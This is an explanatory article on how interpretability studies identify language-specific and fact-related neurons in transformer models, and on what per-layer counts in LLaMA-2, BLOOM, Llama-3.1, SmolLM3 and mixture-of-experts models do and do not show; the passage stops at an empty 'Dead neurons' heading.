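# Counting neurons by layer in transformer models: what bottom and top distributions show about function

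## Neurons, layers and how a neuron gets a label

A transformer language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers, each containing thousands of small computing units called neurons. Researchers have labelled many individual neurons by function, such as responding to French or helping the model recall that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. Many of these studies then count the labelled neurons in each layer to infer what the early and late layers do. In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) label about 1% of a model's neurons as language-specific and find most of them near the two ends of the stack. They conclude that the bottom layers, nearest the input, convert each language into a shared representation, and that the top layers, nearest the output, convert that representation back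 into the vocabulary of a particular language.

### Inside a transformer layer

Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, which works on each position separately. Both take a token's current vector, called the residual stream, as input and add their result to it. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) describe a neuron as reading from the stream when it detects certain directions in it, and writing to the stream when it adds a direction of its own. All layers share this stream, so a neuron in layer 30 may be responding to something that layer 2 wrote. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

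The plain feed-forward block has the formula

$$\text{FFN}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x)$$

where $x$ is the residual-stream vector at one position (after a rescaling step), $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are matrices whose values come from training, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. A neuron is one hidden unit between the two matrices. For neuron $j$, the block multiplies $x$ by row $j$ of $W_{\text{in}}$ and applies $\sigma$. The resulting number $a_j$ is the neuron's activation, and the block adds $a_j$ times column $j$ of $W_{\text{out}}$ to the stream. In the oldest version $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers by zero, so a neuron is either silent or positive.

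LLaMA-2 70B, the model that Tang and colleagues analyse most closely, has 28,672 such neurons in each of its 80 layers, about 2.29 million in all. Studies differ in which units they count. For the smaller LLaMA-2 7B, Tang and colleagues report roughly 352,000 neurons, while Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024) report 1,359,872 in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*. The larger count works out to 42,496 units per layer, which matches the summed output widths of all seven weight matrices in a LLaMA-2 layer, four of them in attention. It therefore appears to include many units that are not feed-forward neurons in the sense used here.

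### Gated neurons and two meanings of "activation"

Most current models use a different block. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested feed-forward blocks that multiply two projections of the input, and found that some of them improved on the usual ReLU and GELU versions. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) describes this gated design as typical of modern models:

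$$\text{FFN}_{\text{gated}}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\big(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. A gated neuron produces a gate output $g_j = \sigma(w_{\text{gate},j}\cdot x)$, a second number $u_j = w_{\text{up},j}\cdot x$, and their product $z_j = g_j u_j$. Only the product scales the neuron's output column, and the scaled column is added to the residual stream.

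Researchers disagree about which of these numbers to call the activation. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) defines it as the product, and *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) also treats the product as the counterpart of a plain neuron's activation. Tang and colleagues instead count a neuron as activated when its gate output, $g_j$, exceeds zero.

The choice can change whether a neuron counts as active. Suppose the gate output is 2 and the second number is −3. The gate rule counts the neuron as active, but the product is −6, so the neuron subtracts its output vector from the stream. Now suppose the gate output is −0.1 and the second number is −5. The gate rule counts the neuron as inactive, but the product is +0.5. Gate outputs can be negative because the usual gate functions dip slightly below zero. Gerstner and Schütze stress that a gated neuron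 can be strongly negative or strongly positive, depending on the context.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) found that, across neurons and seven languages, gate outputs exceeded zero about 25% of the time and products about 50% of the time. The product is positive about half the time in every language, so its sign carries little information about which language the model is reading. When the researchers chose neurons by the sign of the product instead of the gate, the Tang method lost most of its precision on Llama-3.1-8B. The ratio of damage in the target language to damage in other languages fell from 22.8 to 4.5, with the intervention still applied at the gate. The method therefore depends on the sign of the gate output, although the neuron passes the product on to the rest of the model.

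### How often a neuron fires

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, points out that any reading of a concept from neurons requires a set of inputs and some arithmetic that turns the resulting activations into one statement per neuron. The main selection methods differ in both.

Tang and colleagues feed a model 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language. For each neuron they compute its activation probability in each language, that is, the share of tokens on which the gate output exceeds zero. They divide these probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1, and take the entropy of the result, a standard measure of how evenly a quantity is spread. The score is the language activation probability entropy, or LAPE:

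$$p_j^k = \Pr(g_j>0 \mid \text{language } k),\qquad q_j^k = \frac{p_j^k}{\sum_{m} p_j^{m}},\qquad \text{LAPE}_j = -\sum_k q_j^k \ln q_j^k$$

This invented example has two neurons and the seven languages that Tang and colleagues use with LLaMA-2. One neuron fires on 30% of tokens in every language. The other fires on 60% of French tokens, 10% of Spanish tokens and 2% of tokens in each of the other five languages.

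| Language | Even neuron: $p$ | $q$ | $-q\ln q$ | French-leaning neuron: $p$ | $q$ | $-q\ln q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.30 | 0.143 | 0.278 | 0.02 | 0.025 | 0.092 |
| Chinese | 0.30 | 0.143 | 0.278 | 0.02 | 0.025 | 0.092 |
| French | 0.30 | 0.143 | 0.278 | 0.60 | 0.750 | 0.216 |
| Spanish | 0.30 | 0.143 | 0.278 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.260 |
| Vietnamese | 0.30 | 0.143 | 0.278 | 0.02 | 0.025 | 0.092 |
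| Indonesian | 0.30 | 0.143 | 0.278 | 0.02 | 0.025 | 0.092 |
| Japanese | 0.30 | 0.143 | 0.278 | 0.02 | 0.025 | 0.092 |
| Sum | 2.10 | 1.000 | **1.946** | 0.80 | 1.000 | **0.937** |

The even neuron scores 1.946, which is $\ln 7$, the highest possible score with seven languages. A neuron that fired in only one language would score 0. The exponential of the score is easier to interpret because it gives an equivalent number of languages, which is 7 for the even neuron and about 2.6 for the French-leaning one.

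Tang and colleagues rank all neurons and keep the 1% with the lowest scores, around 23,000 in LLaMA-2 70B. Because this cutoff is relative, it selects neurons in every model, whether or not the model's neurons differ much between languages. The score also does not depend on how active a neuron is overall, since dividing all seven probabilities by ten would leave the table's $q$ columns unchanged. Tang and colleagues therefore add a minimum activation probability. They call the selected neurons "language-specific neurons". *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) uses the same score but calls them "language-associated", which is more accurate because the French-leaning neuron above still fires on one Spanish token in ten.

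### How well a neuron separates two classes of text

Kojima and colleagues treat each neuron as a classifier. They collect 500 texts in each of six languages and pick a target language, such as French. The 500 French texts are the positive class and the other 2,500 are the negative class. For each neuron, they average the activation over all tokens in a text, then measure how well this average distinguishes the French texts from the others.

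Their measure is average precision. It is calculated by ranking the texts from highest to lowest activation, finding the share of French texts in the ranking up to and including each French text, and averaging those shares. If two of six texts are French, a neuron whose activations place them first and third scores (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83, and one whose activations place them fifth and sixth scores (1/5 + 2/6)/2, or 0.27.

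A very low score is also informative, because the neuron's value drops when the text is French. Kojima and colleagues therefore select the 1,000 highest-scoring and the 1,000 lowest-scoring neurons for each language. An experiment with BLOOM-1.7B supports including the lowest-scoring ones. They held selected neurons at values typical of Chinese text and let the model generate text freely. Chinese made up 89% of the outputs when they held only the bottom 1,000 neurons, compared with 1% when they held only the top 1,000 and 6% without any intervention.

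Unlike LAPE, this method uses the size of an activation as well as its sign. It also selects a fixed number of neurons, 2,000 per language, from models with about 221,000 to 2.1 million units.

### How much of an answer a neuron accounts for

Both methods so far measure how a neuron responds to text. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, measure what a neuron contributes to an output. They worked with BERT, an older model that fills in blanks, and gave it prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". For each neuron they imagine raising the activation from zero to its actual value $\bar a_j$ and add up how the probability $P$ of the correct answer changes along the way. The technique is known as integrated gradients:

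$$\text{Attr}(a_j) = \bar a_j\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha\,\bar a_j)}{\partial a_j}\,d\alpha$$

In practice, the method approximates the integral with 20 steps. It keeps the neurons that score above 0.2 times the highest score for the prompt, then discards those that don't recur across enough differently worded prompts for the same fact. The required share of prompts starts at 70% and is adjusted until the average number of neurons is between two and five. The small size of the resulting sets, 4.13 neurons per fact on average, is therefore partly a result of this chosen range.

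A neuron can fire strongly while a model answers a question and have almost no effect on the answer. Dai and colleagues showed this by repeating their procedure with the activation value in place of the attribution score, which also yielded about four neurons per fact. Setting the neurons selected by attribution to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, compared with 1.5% for the neurons selected by activation. The neurons selected by activation were nearly as active on random prompts (2.24) as on prompts that expressed the fact (2.47), and pairs of unrelated facts shared about two of them.

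The 29% needs some care because the suppression test measures something close to what was used to pick the neurons. With all other neurons held fixed, the integral above equals $P(\bar a_j) - P(0)$, which is how much the answer's probability would fall if that one neuron were set to zero.

### Neurons with several meanings

A label names one thing a neuron responds to, but the neuron may respond to others too. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it activates for several seemingly unrelated concepts. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a model with more concepts to represent than neurons stores them as overlapping patterns, so each neuron takes part in several. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, lists it among the field's core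 hypotheses.

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, found that some of the apparent mixing comes from neurons responding to a shared word. A neuron that activates for both a financial bank and a river bank, for example, may be detecting the word "bank". They compared pairs of sentences that shared a word but not its meaning with pairs that shared a meaning but not the word. The shared word produced more overlap in neuron activity in all nine models they tested, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. The effect weakened with depth. Their index of how far word form outweighs meaning fell from 0.74 to 0.29 across the layers of GPT-2.

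This matters for counts of language neurons, though Ait Hou and Hwa did not study other languages. Languages differ most obviously in their word forms. If bottom-layer neurons respond largely to word forms, a selection method will label many of them as specific to one language even if they detect only a frequent word or a character sequence.

### From a count to a function

Studies that infer the role of a layer from a count of neurons rely on four claims:

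1. These neurons respond selectively, for instance to French.
2. They cluster in certain layers.
3. The model needs them for the task.
4. Therefore those layers perform the function, for instance converting French into a shared representation.

LAPE and average precision measure selectivity directly, but only on the texts the researchers chose. French and Japanese Wikipedia, for example, differ in topics and formatting as well as in language. Wilam objects that samples of real text, including those of Tang and colleagues, don't control for such factors, and he demonstrates a stricter design for computer code. To find neurons that respond to a `for` loop, he subtracts the response to the same word inside a comment or a string, so that a neuron doesn't get the label just for responding to the word.

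Clustering is calculated by counting labelled neurons, so any errors in the labels carry over. It also does not show whether the model uses those neurons. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), which proposes a way to steer a model towards a chosen language, explicitly distinguishes what LAPE shows, which is where selective units are and whether their activity correlates with a language, from the causal question of what changes the language in which a model starts to write, which needs other evidence.

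The usual evidence that a model needs certain neurons comes from ablation, in which researchers replace those neurons' activations with zero or an average and measure what the model loses. When Tang and colleagues switched off one language's neurons, the model got worse mostly in that language. This is evidence that the set of neurons matters, but because they switched off the neurons in all layers together, it does not separate the contribution of the bottom layers from that of the top layers.

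The largest inference is from which neurons are needed to what a layer does. A layer also contains attention and many neurons without a label. The even neuron in the table above has the worst possible LAPE score, but it could still be indispensable for French if French and six other languages all depend on it. A middle layer full of such neurons would look empty in the count. Selective neurons may only detect which language is present in the residual stream while other components do the converting. Tang and colleagues offer some further support for their reading by showing that the model's internal representations of translated sentences grow more alike over the first layers and diverge again towards the end, roughly the reverse of the neuron counts. This is another correlation, and it describes the whole residual stream, to which every component contributes. Kojima and colleagues found a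 similar distribution and present the same account of the first and last layers as one possible interpretation, drawing on earlier work on a different kind of model.

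## Where studies have found specialised neurons

Researchers who count language-specific neurons agree that many of these neurons are in layers near the output. Their results differ for the layers near the input, where some models have a second large group and others have almost none.

### The profile of LLaMA-2

Tang and colleagues assigned around 23,000 neurons in LLaMA-2 70B to at least one of seven languages. They report about 7,000 in the second of the 80 layers, about 100 in each of layers 5 to 47, and over 1,000 in each of the last four. They call this distribution a skewed "U" shape.

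The per-layer figures count a neuron once for each language it belongs to, so a neuron that belongs to both French and Spanish counts twice. The appendix lists 6,884 of these assignments in layer 2 and 34,527 in the whole model, or about one and a half per neuron. Layer 2 therefore has 20% of the assignments, not the 30% that comes from dividing 7,000 assignments by 23,000 neurons. Layer 2's share is still sixteen times the average for a layer, and slightly more than that of the last four layers combined (6,581 assignments).

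The peak at the bottom is also very narrow. In this model, most of the bottom-layer assignments are in layer 2. Layer 1 has 795, layer 3 has 26 and layer 4 has 543.

The count rises twice in the upper half, so it fits the U-shaped description only loosely. It jumps from 110 in layer 47 to over 400 in layer 48, climbs to 762 in layer 60, falls to about 360 around layer 70, and then rises to 1,878 in layer 79. The two rises come from different languages, so a profile that pools all languages can have a shape that no single language has. French, Spanish and Indonesian make up 74% of the assignments in layer 60, while Chinese and Japanese make up 51% in layer 80.

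English has only 836 dedicated neurons, compared with roughly 5,000 to 6,200 for each of the other six languages. Tang and colleagues suggest that English needs fewer because it makes up about 90% of the training text.

Tang and colleagues also publish counts for two smaller LLaMA-2 models and for BLOOM-7B, which was trained on many languages in more balanced proportions. The table below divides each model's layers into quarters. The first four rows use Tang and colleagues' counts, which include a neuron once for every language it belongs to. The last two rows come from *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, which counts each neuron once. All six rows use LAPE.

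| Model | Layers | Total count | Bottom quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 32 | 5,024 | 28% | 6% | 25% | 40% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 40 | 8,238 | 30% | 11% | 25% | 33% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 80 | 34,527 | 27% | 7% | 22% | 44% |
| BLOOM-7B | 30 | 6,070 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 4,587 | 5% | 4% | 24% | 67% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 36 | 3,962 | 14% | 2% | 20% | 64% |

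(BLOOM's 30 layers do not divide by four, so the layers on the boundaries count half on each side.)

The three LLaMA-2 models are very similar. Each has between 27% and 30% of its assignments in the bottom quarter, nearly all in the first one or two layers. In the 7B model, the first layer alone has 23%.

BLOOM-7B has no peak in the bottom layers. Its first ten layers contain 10 of the 6,070 assignments, and its last five contain 89%. Indonesian accounts for nearly half of the total, but the other five languages are just as rare in the early layers. Tang and colleagues conclude that language-specific neurons lie mainly in the bottom and top layers of large language models. Their tables support this for LLaMA-2, but for BLOOM they support only the claim about the top layers.

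### Curves fitted to layer positions

Kojima and colleagues report a similar profile for eight models from three families: XGLM, BLOOM and LLaMA-2. They summarise it with a fitted curve. With the bottom of the stack at 0 and the top at 1, they treat the positions of the selected neurons as draws from a beta distribution, whose density is

$$f(x)\;\propto\;x^{\alpha-1}(1-x)^{\beta-1},\qquad 0<x<1$$

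The parameter $\alpha$ controls the bottom end of the curve. If $\alpha$ is below 1, the exponent of $x$ is negative and the curve rises steeply towards the first layer, while if it is above 1, the curve falls to zero there. $\beta$ does the same for the top end. The curve is therefore U-shaped when both are below 1, has a hump in the middle when both are above 1, and climbs all the way to the output when $\alpha$ is above 1 and $\beta$ is below 1.

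They fitted separate curves to the highest-scoring neurons for each language, the lowest-scoring ones, and 1,000 from the middle of the ranking. For German in XGLM-564M, the curve for the highest-scoring neurons is a U, with $\alpha = 0.66$ and $\beta = 0.61$. The curve for the middle neurons, whose activations carry little information about whether a text is German, is a hump, with $\alpha = 1.29$ and $\beta = 1.41$. Both groups come from the same model and the same texts, so the difference shows that the U is specific to strongly selective neurons and is not simply the layout of all the units in the model.

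The evidence is much more consistent for the top than for the bottom. Across 96 fits, covering eight models, six languages and two groups of selected neurons, $\beta$ is always below 1, but $\alpha$ is above 1 in 13. Those 13 include German in all three BLOOM models, whose training data did not officially include German, and French and Spanish in LLaMA-2 7B.

An $\alpha$ below 1 is also a weak criterion, because it shows that the curve turns upwards at the bottom but not how many neurons lie there. The fit for the highest-scoring English neurons in LLaMA-2 7B has $\alpha = 0.91$ and $\beta = 0.33$. Both values are below 1, so the fit counts as evidence for the U, but integrating the curve gives about 11% of the neurons in the bottom quarter of the layers and 61% in the top quarter. An even spread would give 25% in each. The same calculation for the German example from XGLM-564M gives 29%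 and 33%, a real but shallow U.

### Newer models

In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) applied LAPE to four more recent models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo-12B, and the 8B and 32B versions of Aya-Expanse, a family built for multilingual use. They used up to 500 megabytes of text in each of 21 languages from CulturaX, a cleaned collection of web pages and Wikipedia articles.

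In Llama-3.1-8B, the selected neurons cluster in layers 17 to 28, peaking at layers 27 and 28. (This paper and the 2026 one number layers from 0, so the last layer is 31.) Layers 0 to 15 have few, apart from small peaks around layers 3 to 4 and 8 to 9. Gurgurov and colleagues found similar patterns in the other three models. They say this contrasts with the earlier reports of specialised neurons in both the bottom and top layers.

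The paper lists BLOOM among the earlier models that differ from its own. But the counts for BLOOM-7B in the table above don't fit that description, because they are even more concentrated in the top layers than those for Llama-3.1-8B.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* later repeated the LAPE count on Llama-3.1-8B with different texts. Its table lists 43, 2, 11, 90, 34, 19, 12 and 5 selected neurons in the first 8 of the 32 layers, which is 216 of the 4,587 selected in total, or 4.7%. The last 8 layers contain 3,077, or 67%. The paper nevertheless describes the profile as U-shaped, with neurons concentrated in the early and late layers.

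The second quarter of the stack contains 204 of the 4,587 selected neurons, almost exactly as many as the first, so the profile is close to flat through the lower half and then rises. A U-shaped profile would have more neurons at the bottom than in the middle. An even spread would put about 143 neurons in each layer, and no layer reaches that average until layer 17. Layer 3 has a small local peak of 90, the highest count in the lower half, but this is too few to call a concentration because it is below the average.

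The count peaks at 691 in layer 28, then drops to 406, 348 and 177 in the last three layers.

SmolLM3-3B comes closer to the description. The first 9 of its 36 layers contain 540 of 3,962 selected neurons, or 13.6%, which is again below an even share. The last 9 contain 2,530, or 64%. But layers 2 and 4 have 145 and 243 neurons, above the average of 110 per layer, while the next nine layers have a total of only 93. This is a second peak, though a much smaller one than in LLaMA-2, and it begins two layers above the input.

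The same paper proposes its own selection method, which compares the full spread of a neuron's gate outputs in each language, not just how often they exceed zero. It reports that the language-specific neurons this method selects cluster even more at the two extremes than those LAPE selects. By quarters, though, almost all of the change is at the top. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top quarter's share rises from 67% under LAPE to 80% under the new method, while the bottom quarter's rises from 4.7% to 5.1%. In SmolLM3-3B, the top share rises from 64% to 75% and the bottom share falls from 13.6% to 13.1%. The one clear exception is the first layer of SmolLM3-3B, whose share rises from 1.1% to 5.8%, as the paper's description would suggest.

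The paper also identifies neurons that distinguish a small group of languages, such as Chinese and Japanese, from the rest, and describes these neurons as rare in the initial layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, 31 of the 654 (4.7%) are in the first eight layers, the same share as for the LAPE neurons whose profile the paper calls U-shaped. The words "U-shaped" and "concentrated" do not have a fixed meaning in these papers, so readers need the counts to tell whether a model has specialised neurons at the bottom.

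Neurons specialised for things other than language identity can also be concentrated near the output. The neurons that Dai and colleagues linked to individual facts in BERT are mostly in its topmost layers.

### Why the profiles differ

The studies differ in their models, texts, languages and selection rules, and sometimes in the units they count. A few comparisons keep enough of these the same to be informative.

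Two of the papers applied LAPE to Llama-3.1-8B. Gurgurov and colleagues used 21 languages and mostly web text, while the 2026 paper used seven languages and Wikipedia. Their results agree closely, with a peak around layers 27 and 28 in both. The 2026 counts also show the two small early bumps, with 90 neurons in layer 3 and 36 and 34 in layers 9 and 10. For this model, neither the choice of texts nor languages seems to explain why the bottom layers have so few specialised neurons.

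Gurgurov and colleagues found many more neurons for languages with non-Latin scripts than for languages with Latin ones, including 1,492 for Tibetan and 681 for Chinese. The neurons for these two languages were also the most concentrated in deep layers. Adding such languages therefore shifts a pooled profile towards the top layers, but the agreement between the two papers suggests that this effect does not explain why Llama-3.1-8B's profile is so top-heavy.

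LLaMA-2 7B and Llama-3.1-8B both have 32 layers, and both counts use Wikipedia text in the same seven languages and select the neurons with the lowest 1% of LAPE scores. Yet the share of selected neurons in the bottom quarter of layers is 28% in one model and 5% in the other. One difference in procedure is that the LLaMA-2 count used 100 million tokens per language and the Llama-3.1 count used 100,000, but this is unlikely to matter much. If a neuron fires on 2% of tokens, an estimate from 100,000 independent tokens has a standard error of about 0.04 percentage points. The true error is larger because tokens from the same article are not independent, but it would have to be many times larger to change the distribution across layers substantially.

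That leaves the model as the most likely source of the difference. But the two models differ in training data, vocabulary and number of neurons per layer, and no one has varied these one at a time. Age is not a good explanation, because BLOOM is older than LLaMA-2 and has the emptiest bottom layers of all. A more multilingual training mix would fit BLOOM and Aya-Expanse, but it does not obviously explain Llama-3.1. Gurgurov and colleagues report that only about 5% of that model's training text was non-English, yet its profile is also late.

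The selection method also matters. In LLaMA-2 7B, Tang and colleagues place 241 of 838 Spanish neurons, or 29%, in the bottom quarter of the stack. The two curves that Kojima and colleagues fitted for Spanish in the same model imply that this quarter holds about 5% of the highest-scoring neurons and 9% of the lowest-scoring ones. Part of this gap may come from the fitting, since 195 of the 241 neurons are in the first layer and a smooth curve with two parameters can miss a spike in a single layer. The gap could also arise because the studies used different texts and scores, or because Kojima and colleagues apparently counted attention outputs along with feed-forward neurons. Separating these causes would require applying both scores to the same units of one model on the same texts.

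### The usual reading and its evidence

Tang and colleagues compared their neuron counts with how similar LLaMA-2 70B's internal representations of translations are, to support the interpretation that the bottom layers lead into a shared space and the top layers lead out of it.

The researchers took open-ended questions that GPT-4 had translated into each language and computed one vector per text at every layer. For each layer, they averaged the similarity between the vectors of texts with the same meaning in different languages. The average rises quickly over the first layers, peaks, then gradually falls to a small value, so the curve is roughly the inverse of the neuron profile.

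A further analysis concerns which language the shared space resembles. For each language $k$, they averaged the vectors of all its texts to get a language vector $v_k$. They then moved every text $h_k$ towards a target language $c$ by swapping one language vector for the other:

$$\hat h_k = h_k - v_k + v_c$$

and measured how similar the moved texts were to their translations in the target language. In LLaMA-2 70B the similarity was clearly highest when the target was English. In BLOOM, several languages, including English and Chinese, scored highly. Tang and colleagues infer that the less common languages are arranged around the dominant ones. This supports the idea of a shared space with English near its centre, but the analysis does not involve the selected neurons, so it can't show that they do the mapping.

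The logit lens provides another kind of evidence about the top layers. This technique applies the model's final matrix to the residual stream after an earlier layer to see which tokens the model would produce if it stopped there. Gurgurov and colleagues used it on six simple questions, such as "What is your name?", in 21 languages, and identified the language of the results with an automatic classifier. In Llama-3.1 and Mistral-Nemo, tokens in the expected language appeared mainly in layers 25 to 30, close to where the language-specific neurons are most common.

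This is consistent with the claim that late layers determine the output language, but the logit lens is biased towards late layers. It uses the final matrix, which was trained to decode the residual stream after the last layer. It would therefore miss an earlier layer's representation of the output language if that matrix could not decode it.

Llama-3.1, Mistral-Nemo and the Aya-Expanse models all have their specialised neurons in the later layers, but uncertainty about the output language followed opposite trends. It was low at first in Llama-3.1 and Mistral-Nemo and rose from around layer 20, while in Aya-Expanse it started high and fell towards the end.

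A more basic problem with the similarity curve is that we should expect the neuron count to be high where similarity is low, whether the neurons convert languages or only detect them. Where French and Japanese versions of a sentence have nearly the same vector, most neurons will respond to both in nearly the same way, so few will qualify as language-specific. Many more can respond differently to the two languages where the vectors are far apart, even if they play no part in conversion. This is only a general tendency, because average similarity is a coarse measure and some neurons will respond to small differences even where it peaks.

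If the neurons did convert one representation into another, a better test would compare their count in each layer with the change in similarity across that layer. Layer 2 of LLaMA-2 70B has 6,884 assignments and layer 3 has 26, so similarity should jump sharply across layer 2 and change much less across layer 3. The argument from mirrored curves does not test this prediction because it compares the count with the level of similarity.

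Neighbouring layers have similar values because each layer only adds to the stream it receives, so two curves over 80 layers do not give 80 independent points of agreement. The agreement comes down to a few broad features, with one curve high at both ends and the other low. Many other quantities in a transformer could change in the same way, since the first layers are close to the input tokens and the last layers are close to the output tokens. The similarity curve also covers only texts that are translations of each other. If unrelated texts also become more alike in the middle layers, part of the rise does not come from shared meaning.

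BLOOM-7B and Llama-3.1-8B have few language-specific neurons in their bottom layers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that mapping a language into a shared space requires many such neurons there. These models might do the mapping with attention, with neurons that respond to many languages, or over more layers. They might also rely less on a shared space. LLaMA-2 could also use attention or neurons that respond to many languages for the mapping, whatever its layer 2 neurons do.

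## How layer size changes the count

Raw counts can be compared fairly between layers that have the same number of neurons. In most dense transformers, where every token passes through every neuron, all layers have the same number. This is true of LLaMA-2 70B, so the peak in its second layer cannot come from that layer's size.

Raw totals from different models are harder to compare. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) used activation entropy to look for neurons specific to languages and cultures in four models, with a target of 1% of the neurons in each. It reports 3,523 neurons for Llama-2-7B, 4,588 for Llama-3.1-8B and 7,373 for Gemma-3-12B. These totals differ only because the models differ in size, since each is almost exactly 1% of the model's neurons. For Qwen2.5-7B, it reports only 1,004 neurons, or about 0.2%.

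Layer width can also vary within one model. In some architectures, layers get wider or narrower with depth. Pruning, which deletes neurons that seem unimportant, can leave more neurons in some layers than in others. The differences are much larger in some mixture-of-experts models, where the first few layers are dense and the rest contain many times more neurons.

### The enrichment ratio

The enrichment ratio corrects for width. It divides a layer's share of the selected neurons by its share of all neurons:

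$$E_l = \frac{k_l/K}{n_l/N}$$

Here $k_l$ is the number of selected neurons in layer $l$, $K$ is the total selected in the model, $n_l$ is the layer's width and $N$ is the total number of neurons. A ratio of 1 means the layer has its proportional share, and a ratio of 2 means it has twice that share.

Small deviations from 1 can arise by chance. If a method picked $K$ of the $N$ neurons at random, the count in layer $l$ would follow a hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. Its mean and standard deviation are

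$$\mathbb{E}[k_l] = K\frac{n_l}{N},\qquad \text{SD}(k_l)=\sqrt{K\,\frac{n_l}{N}\Big(1-\frac{n_l}{N}\Big)\frac{N-K}{N-1}}$$

The enrichment ratio is the observed count divided by the count expected by chance. For the LAPE count on Llama-3.1-8B, the expected count is 143 per layer, with a standard deviation of 12.

The formula requires counting each neuron once. Tang and colleagues' tables report language assignments instead, so they can be used to calculate a ratio but not this standard deviation. The formula also understates how much real profiles vary, because neurons in the same layer read the same residual stream and their scores may rise or fall together. A layer can therefore lie many standard deviations from the expected count without having any special function, so the size of the ratio is more informative than its statistical significance.

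In a pruned model, the ratio corrects for how many neurons remain but not for which ones pruning removed. If pruning mostly removed neurons that rarely fire, that alone could make a heavily pruned layer's ratio high or low.

### A model with dense and expert layers

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward block with many smaller ones, called experts. A router selects a few experts for each token, so most of the layer's neurons do not run for that token.

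The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 61 layers, of which the first three are dense. Each of the other 58 has 256 routed experts and one shared expert, with 2,048 neurons per expert, or 526,336 per layer. Each token passes through eight routed experts and the shared expert, so it uses 18,432 neurons in each of these layers. The calculation below assumes that each dense layer also has 18,432 neurons.

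| | Dense layer | Expert layer |
|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 3 | 58 |
| Neurons per layer | 18,432 | 526,336 |
| Expected count if 1% of all neurons are selected at random | 184 | 5,263 |
| Standard deviation | 14 | 72 |

If neurons were selected at random, the count per layer would jump from 184 to 5,263 at the fourth layer. The three dense layers make up 5% of the layers but would contain only 0.18% of the selected neurons. A reader who saw only the raw counts might conclude that the bottom of the model has no specialised neurons.

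A real concentration in the dense layers could be hard to see in such a profile. If a method selected 600 neurons in the first layer, the enrichment ratio would be 3.3, far above chance, but the raw count would be about a ninth of that in a typical expert layer.

The raw count is enough to show that a layer contains many French neurons. The layer's width is part of the reason there are so many, but this claim needs no correction for width. The ratio is needed to show that neurons in that layer are more likely than others to be specific to French.

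### Counting all experts or only the active ones

In *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied how models that take speech as input judge whether a speaker is cognitively impaired. They counted every unit of every expert as a neuron. One model, Qwen3-Omni-30B, has 48 layers, each with 128 experts of 768 neurons, or 4,718,592 neurons in total. Because its layers are the same size, raw counts can be compared across them even though the model uses experts.

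When the router does not send a token to an expert, Zhao and colleagues record an activation of zero for all of that expert's neurons. This has the advantage of measuring every neuron on the same tokens. But a neuron's activation probability then combines two things:

$$\Pr(\text{fires}) = \Pr(\text{token reaches the expert})\times\Pr(\text{fires}\mid\text{token reaches the expert})$$

This can create language-specific neurons. Suppose a router sends 30% of French tokens to one expert, but only 1% of the tokens in each of six other languages. A neuron in that expert fires on half of the tokens it receives, whatever their language. Its activation probability is 15% for French and 0.5% for each of the others, which gives a LAPE score of 0.75, equivalent to firing equally often on about two languages. If the calculation used only the tokens that reached the expert, the neuron would get the maximum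 score of 1.95. The preference for French comes from the router, but the count would attribute it to the neuron and potentially to hundreds of others in the same expert.

Routers treat different kinds of text differently. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* compared two 16-billion-parameter models on three domains of text and found that experts specialised more by domain in the model trained with DeepSeek-V3's main load-balancing method. The comparison did not test languages.

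In DeepSeek-V3, the minimum activation probability that Tang and colleagues require could exclude nearly all the routed neurons if it were set to suit the dense layers. A routed expert receives 3.1% of tokens on average, so a neuron in an average expert cannot fire more often than that.

One alternative is to measure each neuron only on the tokens that reach its expert. Zhao and colleagues store the token counts needed for this calculation. This method separates a neuron's selectivity from the router's, but leaves less data for each neuron. From 100,000 tokens of a language, an average routed expert in DeepSeek-V3 would receive about 3,100, and some would receive far fewer.

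Another option is to count only the active neurons. They change from token to token, so they cannot form a fixed list, but they can give an average:

$$\bar k_l = \sum_e r_e k_e$$

where $k_e$ is the number of selected neurons in expert $e$ and $r_e$ is the share of tokens that reach it. In DeepSeek-V3, a random 1% selection would give an average of 184 active selected neurons in an expert layer, the same as in a dense layer, and the jump would disappear.

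The average suits claims about how the model processes a token, while the full count suits claims about where it stores specialised neurons. For a claim about French, $r_e$ should be measured on French text. If the router sends French tokens mainly to experts with many French neurons, the average will be higher than under random routing.

### Dead neurons

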